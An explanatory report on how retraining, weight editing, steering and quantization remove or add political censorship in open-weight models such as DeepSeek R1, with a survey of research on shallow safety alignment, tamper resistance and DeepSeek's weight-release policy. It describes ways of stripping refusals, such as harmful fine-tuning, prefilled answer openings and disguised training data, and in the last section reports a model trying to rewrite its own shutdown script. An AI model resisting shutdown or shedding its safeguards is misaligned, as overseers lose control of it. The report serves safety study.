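To show that a state had changed a Western model's political dispositions, researchers would need the weights from before and after the retraining, and would have to run both without filters and with the same instructions on a broad set of political questions. The published accounts of the Apple, OpenAI and ALLaM projects don't include such a comparison. Huawei did compare DeepSeek-R1-Safe with the original R1, but R1 is a Chinese model and already followed many of China's content rules.

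The closest evidence is Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, but it does not show what happens when a government chooses the post-training examples and checks the replies.

ALLaM offers the best chance to find out, if researchers can get the weights of the models in the paper. They could ask Llama 2 13B and ALLaM 13B the same questions about Saudi Arabia, its neighbours and unrelated countries. They would need to ask in English as well as Arabic, because Llama 2's Arabic is so poor that its mistakes could look like evasion. A change in answers about Saudi Arabia but not about similar governments would suggest political adaptation. More caution about every government would point more to ordinary safety training.

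The two 7B models could also be compared with each other. One started from Llama 2 and the other from random weights, but both were trained on the same mixture of Arabic and English text in the last stage of pretraining. If they also had the same post-training, any political differences between them would probably come from how they started. If the Llama-based model consistently answered more like Llama 2 than the other model did, that would suggest that some of Meta's training had survived more than a trillion tokens of further pretraining. Similar answers from both would be harder to interpret, because the later training might have overridden what Llama 2 had learned, or the other model might have learned similar views from the 4 trillion tokens of English text it was trained on first.

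## Where the cases agree and differ, and what explains it

This table compares the models that someone retrained, edited or steered. It omits the Apple and OpenAI projects because neither company has published measurements.

| Starting model → new version | Direction | Method | Data | Measured change | Side effects | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 → R1 1776 | Removing censorship | Fine-tuning | 40,000 prompts | Censored answers: about 85% → 0% | Worse at mathematics in Chinese; refusals returned in an 8-bit 70B version | Perplexity; Microsoft (mathematics); Rager and colleagues (8-bit version) |
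| R1 → MAI-DS-R1 | Removing censorship, adding safety refusals | Fine-tuning | 350,000 political and 110,000 safety examples | Blocked topics answered: 30.7% → 99.3%; harmful requests fulfilled: 44.1% → 20.9% | Little change on most tests | Microsoft |
| R1 → R1 Slim | Removing censorship | Compression, weight removal, retraining | Not disclosed | No rate published | "Minimal" loss, no scores | Multiverse |
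| Qwen3.8-27B → Interpretic's version | Removing censorship | Weight edit | Not disclosed | Censored answers: 86.7% → 3.5% | Unclear | Interpretic |
| Qwen3-Coder → Hirundo's version | Removing censorship | Unlearning | Unclear | Censored or slanted answers: 46.6% → 4.0% | Little change on other programming tasks | Hirundo |
| 80B Qwen, steered | Removing censorship | Steering, weights unchanged | No training | Refusals: 92.35% → 23.82% | Engineering questions: about 77% → 68% | García-Ferrero and colleagues |
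| R1 → Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Adding refusals, political and other | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Not disclosed | Blocks nearly 100% of ordinary harmful requests | Loss of less than 1% | Huawei |
| R1 → China Unicom's DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Adding refusals, political and other | Fine-tuning | About 50,000 examples | Risky questions refused: +13.39 points | Graduate-level science: −1.8 points | China Unicom |
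| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek's 70B model | Adding censorship, perhaps by accident | Distillation | About 800,000 examples, political share unknown | Refused groups of Chinese political topics: 0 → 12 | More caution on a few other subjects | Rager and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B → test model | Adding censorship | Fine-tuning | 30 template answers, 1,000 other examples | Censored 95.5% of Taiwan prompts | Spread to other political topics; more skipped reasoning in science | Naseh and colleagues |
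| Llama 2 13b → test model | Adding slant | Further pretraining | 6,400 articles | Answers more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time | Spread to other languages | Waight and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B → ALLaM 13B | Arabic language and culture; political direction unknown | Further pretraining, then post-training | 1.2 trillion tokens, about 6 million examples, 245,000 preference pairs | No political measurement | Better general knowledge in both languages | Bari and colleagues |

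Most of these projects changed the models' political answers a great deal but barely changed their average scores on ordinary tests. When testers did find damage, it was often to an ability the developer had not meant to change, such as mathematics in Chinese or reasoning about chemistry.

Most of the figures come from whoever changed the model. R1 1776 has had the most outside testing and has the most known faults. The other models may seem to have fewer faults partly because fewer people have checked them.

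### Is removing censorship easier than adding it?

Naseh and colleagues needed 30 template answers to make a model censor, while Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to stop R1 from censoring and Microsoft used 350,000 examples. The tasks differ too much to conclude from these numbers that adding censorship is far easier than removing it. The 30 answers covered one topic in a model with 7 billion parameters. Perplexity's prompts covered about 300 topics in several languages, or roughly 130 prompts per topic, and R1 is almost 100 times as large. Perplexity also had no reason to look for the smallest number that would work.

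Research on ordinary safety training offers a closer comparison. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its weights, or about four passes through the examples. Naseh and colleagues used five passes to add refusals on a single subject to a model of the same size. The comparison is still imperfect, because Qi, Panda and colleagues removed refusals of harmful requests in general. But these results don't suggest that removing refusals takes much more training than adding them.

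Good training examples are harder to write for removing censorship than for adding it, because each question needs its own answer and each answer has to be true. To add censorship, a developer can pair every question with the same refusal, which worked better than ten different template answers in Naseh and colleagues' experiment.

A fair test would use one model and one set of topics. Researchers could take the Qwen model that had learned to censor Taiwan and count how many full answers it takes to bring its censorship rate back to where it started.

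### Training that mostly changes the first few words

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training is so quick to undo because it mostly changes how an answer begins. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

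To measure the effect of these openings, the researchers took two models that had only been through pretraining and wrote the first words of their answers for them. These are the shares of answers that were harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

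Adding five words made models without safety training almost as safe as the chat versions, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues also found that the pretrained and chat models differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a harmful answer. When they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than 50% as the supplied text got longer.

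The usual training methods may encourage this. People who write example refusals don't normally start by helping and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for what would follow one.

R1's censorship looks similar in some ways. Writing the start of R1's reasoning for it usually restored full answers, and a single line break may determine whether DeepSeek's smaller models censor their answers.

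But the first few words of a response can't explain everything. Qiu and colleagues looked closely at the 99 topics with the most censored articles in their source. For nearly all of them, R1's reasoning contained more of the topic's keywords than its answer did, though this may be because the reasoning was longer. CrowdStrike's result is stronger evidence, since R1 sometimes planned a programming task in detail and then refused it. If only the opening mattered, R1 should have continued once it got past it.

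*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests a possible reason why R1 sometimes refuses after reasoning normally. The paper's experiment inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's reply partway through a harmful answer. The activations at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly further into the answer. The model therefore still had information about the harm, which showed up when a new reply started. R1 also starts anew when it writes its final answer after the marker that closes its reasoning, so the same effect might explain its refusals. However, the experiment concerned harmful requests, not Chinese politics.

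The return of censorship in the 8-bit version of R1 1776 fits this account quite well, because that version refused without reasoning first. If rounding the weights changed only the start of the response, supplying the first words of the 8-bit model's reasoning should bring back its full answers. If it still refused, rounding would have affected more than the start.

### Drift back towards pretraining

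Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility of post-training by the amount of data behind it. They treat a language model as a compression program, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text. Suppose a model has learned from a large dataset, such as its pretraining text, and from a small one, such as examples of safe answers. It then trains on a little new data. Under simplifying assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that its fit to both older datasets gets worse, in roughly this proportion:

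loss of fit to the small dataset ≈ k × loss of fit to the large dataset

Here k is the size of the large dataset divided by the size of the small one. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the set of safe answers, the model loses its fit to the safe answers about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They use the term "elasticity" for the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

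One of their experiments tested whether it is easier to move a model back to an earlier stage of training than to move it forward. They fine-tuned models in three stages, saved a copy after each stage, and had the copies answer new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (the forward step) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (the backward step). The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, was lower for the backward step in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were tiny (such as 0.1719 against 0.1721) and others were larger (such as 0.1666 against 0.2346). This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because the later copies had also seen more examples and may simply have become better at predicting this kind of text.

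In a second experiment, which bears more directly on retraining, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster over the first few unsafe examples before the decline slowed. The first drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining. The largest model in these tests had 7 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to one as large as R1. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to single training examples.

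If elasticity applies to political censorship, removing censorship should be easier than adding it, provided the pretraining text discussed the forbidden topics freely. In Chinese, much of the available text repeats state media, so the difference might be smaller or even reversed. That would fit China Media Project's finding that R1 1776 kept to the official line in Chinese, but so would several other explanations.

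Elasticity does not explain the relapse of R1 1776 well. The version that Rager and colleagues tested began as Llama 3.3 70B, in which they found no refusals on Chinese politics, so a drift towards Llama's pretraining should have moved the model further from censorship. Instead, it returned to the behaviour it had learned from DeepSeek's post-training.

The theorem can also apply to two rounds of post-training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make the 70B model. If Perplexity retrained it on the same 40,000 prompts it used for the full R1, k would be 20, and Perplexity's changes would be more fragile than DeepSeek's. But only some of DeepSeek's examples concerned politics, and the share is unknown. The theorem also describes training on new data, whereas rounding the weights involves no training, so it offers at most a loose analogy for the relapse.

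### Slant that remains after the refusals

A model that stops refusing may still repeat claims from its pretraining data. Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13b on Chinese state-scripted news, then put it through standard post-training in English. Its answers in Chinese were still more favourable to the government than the unaltered model's almost 80% of the time. The post-training didn't remove the slant, but it was in another language and wasn't designed to remove it.

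Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models, which described China's institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English when answering questions from real users. The gap was larger in bigger models, and they found a similar gap for questions about Russia and North Korea. These tests can't show the cause as directly as the Llama experiment because the companies don't publish their training data.

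*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a lasting effect on a broader disposition. The researchers pretrained some models on extra text about AI systems behaving well, then gave all the models the same post-training. The model with the extra text made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for an otherwise similar model without it. But a model pretrained on extra text about AI behaving badly also behaved better than the models without extra text. The paper suggests that early exposure to a bad behaviour can make it easier for post-training to target. By the same logic, deliberately training against state slant might work better than ordinary post-training.

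*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) proposes that post-training may not change a behaviour that is consistent with the character the model learned in pretraining. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. If the argument is right, a slant that a model absorbed from state media as ordinary background might survive training that removes the model's more conspicuous refusals.

Pretraining on state media doesn't explain why censorship returned in R1 1776 either. Such pretraining tends to produce favourable answers, whereas the 8-bit model refused to answer, in both English and Chinese. The pretraining could help explain why the version on Perplexity's website gave China Media Project official positions in Chinese.

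Perplexity's service can search the web and give the model the pages it finds, so some of the official wording could also have come from Chinese state media, if the search found any, instead of the weights. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that supplying models with state media aimed at foreign readers increases the differences between their answers in different languages. Researchers could check the source of the wording by asking the downloaded model the same questions without a search.

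### From cheap retraining to a wider worry

These cases support a more general argument about AI safety:

1. Commercial pressure leads developers to release well-behaved models.
2. A later owner of the weights can cheaply retrain a model to behave differently.
3. Therefore, a model's good behaviour on the market does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

The second premise has the strongest support. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each model and method, they ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings, keeping only results where the score on a test of general knowledge fell by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance. Hossain and colleagues conclude that safety training doesn't persist once someone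 can modify the weights.

Ji and colleagues draw a similar lesson about open release, warning that attackers would gain an advantage over defenders if ways to reverse alignment with few resources became available. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) applies the point to R1, arguing that people can turn the same weights into "divergent normative regimes depending on who controls post-training and deployment".

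The premise about commercial pressure is weaker. Perplexity retrained R1 partly because censored answers were bad for its business, but Nvidia sold access to the original. In China, a company offering a public chatbot has to follow official limits on political content. Commercial pressure leads companies to make models that suit their customers and regulators, which does not always mean the models behave well. The conclusion still holds, because it depends mainly on how easily a later owner can retrain the model.

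The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that most later owners will make a model worse, or that they could change any disposition they wanted to.

#### Political refusals may be unusually shallow

One reply is that political censorship is a poor guide to how easily other values can be changed. R1's template answers cover a limited set of questions, and a few words of prompting can bypass them. Honesty or concern for other people might depend on much more of a model's training and be harder to change. *Alignment Pretraining* gives this reply some support, since it found that a broad tendency from pretraining lasted through later training. But that later training was meant to make the models behave well, so the result doesn't show that the tendency would survive an owner's attempt to remove it.

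TamperBench doesn't settle the question, because Hossain and colleagues also measured whether models complied with harmful requests. A better test would measure several dispositions in one model, such as honesty, political slant and refusal of dangerous requests, and compare how much retraining each takes to reverse.

Lin rejects the simplest version of the idea that post-training is shallow. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and pretraining has already given the model some values, so post-training is not a filter that can be removed to reveal a neutral model. On this view, R1's censorship is part of what the model learned, but an owner can partly edit it. The relapse of R1 1776 is consistent with this, since Perplexity's edit worked in one numerical format and failed in another. Lin also expects such changes to have side effects, but those in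 the table have mostly been small, at least on the tests run so far.

#### Closed weights

A developer can prevent most of this by keeping the weights private, because outsiders then can't edit, steer or compress the model. They may still be able to retrain it, since some companies sell access to fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite work in which people disguised harmful training data to get past a provider's checks.

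Keeping the weights closed also doesn't stop the developer from changing the model for a powerful customer, as OpenAI was reportedly doing for the Emirati government. Lin adds that outsiders can't tell whether a closed model's behaviour comes from its weights or from a filter, so such a change would be harder to find than one in R1.

#### Retraining as correction

Cheap retraining also lets people correct a model's faults. If R1's political training had been impossible to undo, Perplexity and Microsoft would have had to use R1 as it was or choose another model. Whether a disposition should last depends on the disposition, and people disagree about which ones a model should have.

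This reply does not refute the argument, because the same techniques also work for an owner with bad aims. But it is a reason not to treat resistance to retraining as good in itself, because a method that protected every refusal equally well would preserve R1's refusals to discuss Tiananmen along with its refusals to help with weapons.

### Attempts to make training last

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model hard to change later. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during the original training, and others disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of Llama 3 8B with such defences, and all five failed under at least one attack. They cite a review noting that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only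 several hundred.

Qi and colleagues proposed a different protection, which lets fine-tuning change the first few tokens of an answer only slightly. This can help a company that sells fine-tuning on its own computers, but it can't protect downloaded weights, because whoever downloads them chooses how to train them.

Other researchers have tried to make refusals extend further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training lowered the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with the new one. The new method also made it harder to get harmful answers by supplying their first words. Such training might defeat the simple prompt that Naseh and colleagues used on R1, but that would not make R1 resistant to full retraining.

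#### Leaving text out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data before pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

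The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times what earlier post-training defences had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Some models combined filtering with a defence against this, but none withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

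The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, using documents that another AI model had rewritten to be wrong. This added little or no protection beyond filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on questions they were supposed to fail. Teaching a model a consistent set of false facts may therefore be harder than Waight and colleagues' success suggests. State-scripted news tells a fairly consistent story and mostly shifts opinions, while the rewritten documents had no common story.

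These results concern knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for what they call propensities, such as following a set of principles. In their tests, models that another team had pretrained on data with toxic text removed were not consistently harder to retrain than models pretrained on unfiltered data. A filter can remove a precise scientific fact because it may appear in only a few documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude, or to comply with a request, from almost any text.

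This distinction implies that political censorship would be hardest to remove from a model that had never learned the censored facts. If a developer removed every account of the Tiananmen crackdown from the pretraining data, no prompt or steering vector could make the model describe it accurately. R1, by contrast, still had much of the knowledge its post-training taught it to withhold.

Even if a model lacked the relevant knowledge, it would be easier to teach it history than biology. O'Brien and colleagues expect a shortage of good training data to slow attackers down. They cite an estimate that a wider collection of datasets and tests, which includes the biology material they used, cost over $200,000 to create. Anyone can download an encyclopedia article about 1989 and add it to a prompt or a training set. A later owner would find it harder to teach the model about obscure local events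 whose records censors had already deleted.

Filtering can also keep a state's slant out of a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda from the pretraining data of a multilingual European model. Its developers paid special attention to topics on which Russian law suppresses opposing views, such as LGBT rights, because the text that remains online tends to reflect the official position. This may give the model a more balanced starting point, but a later owner could probably still add the slant back, since Waight and colleagues needed only 6,400 articles to shift Llama 2.

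### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

DeepSeek itself now treats downloadable weights as a separate risk. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy under which it approves each model's weights separately from its website and API. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will assess four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will place each model in one of three tiers for each area:

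| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

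According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and several of its teams. It may invite outside experts, but DeepSeek still judges its own models.

Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that surround its hosted service. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, mentioned in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them.

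The policy also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive but isn't inclined to from one that is both able and inclined. For downloadable weights, this distinction is useful only as long as the model's inclinations stay the same. A model might pass because it rarely tries to deceive anyone, and a later owner might then train it to deceive.

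Testing without filters shows how a model behaves as downloaded, but not how it behaves after someone has fine-tuned it. The published accounts of the policy don't mention testing after fine-tuning. DeepSeek could add this by applying several of TamperBench's attacks to each model before release and basing the model's tier on the worst result. Political censorship isn't among the four risk areas, so the policy wouldn't require DeepSeek to check whether a model's template answers survive retraining, or to remove them.
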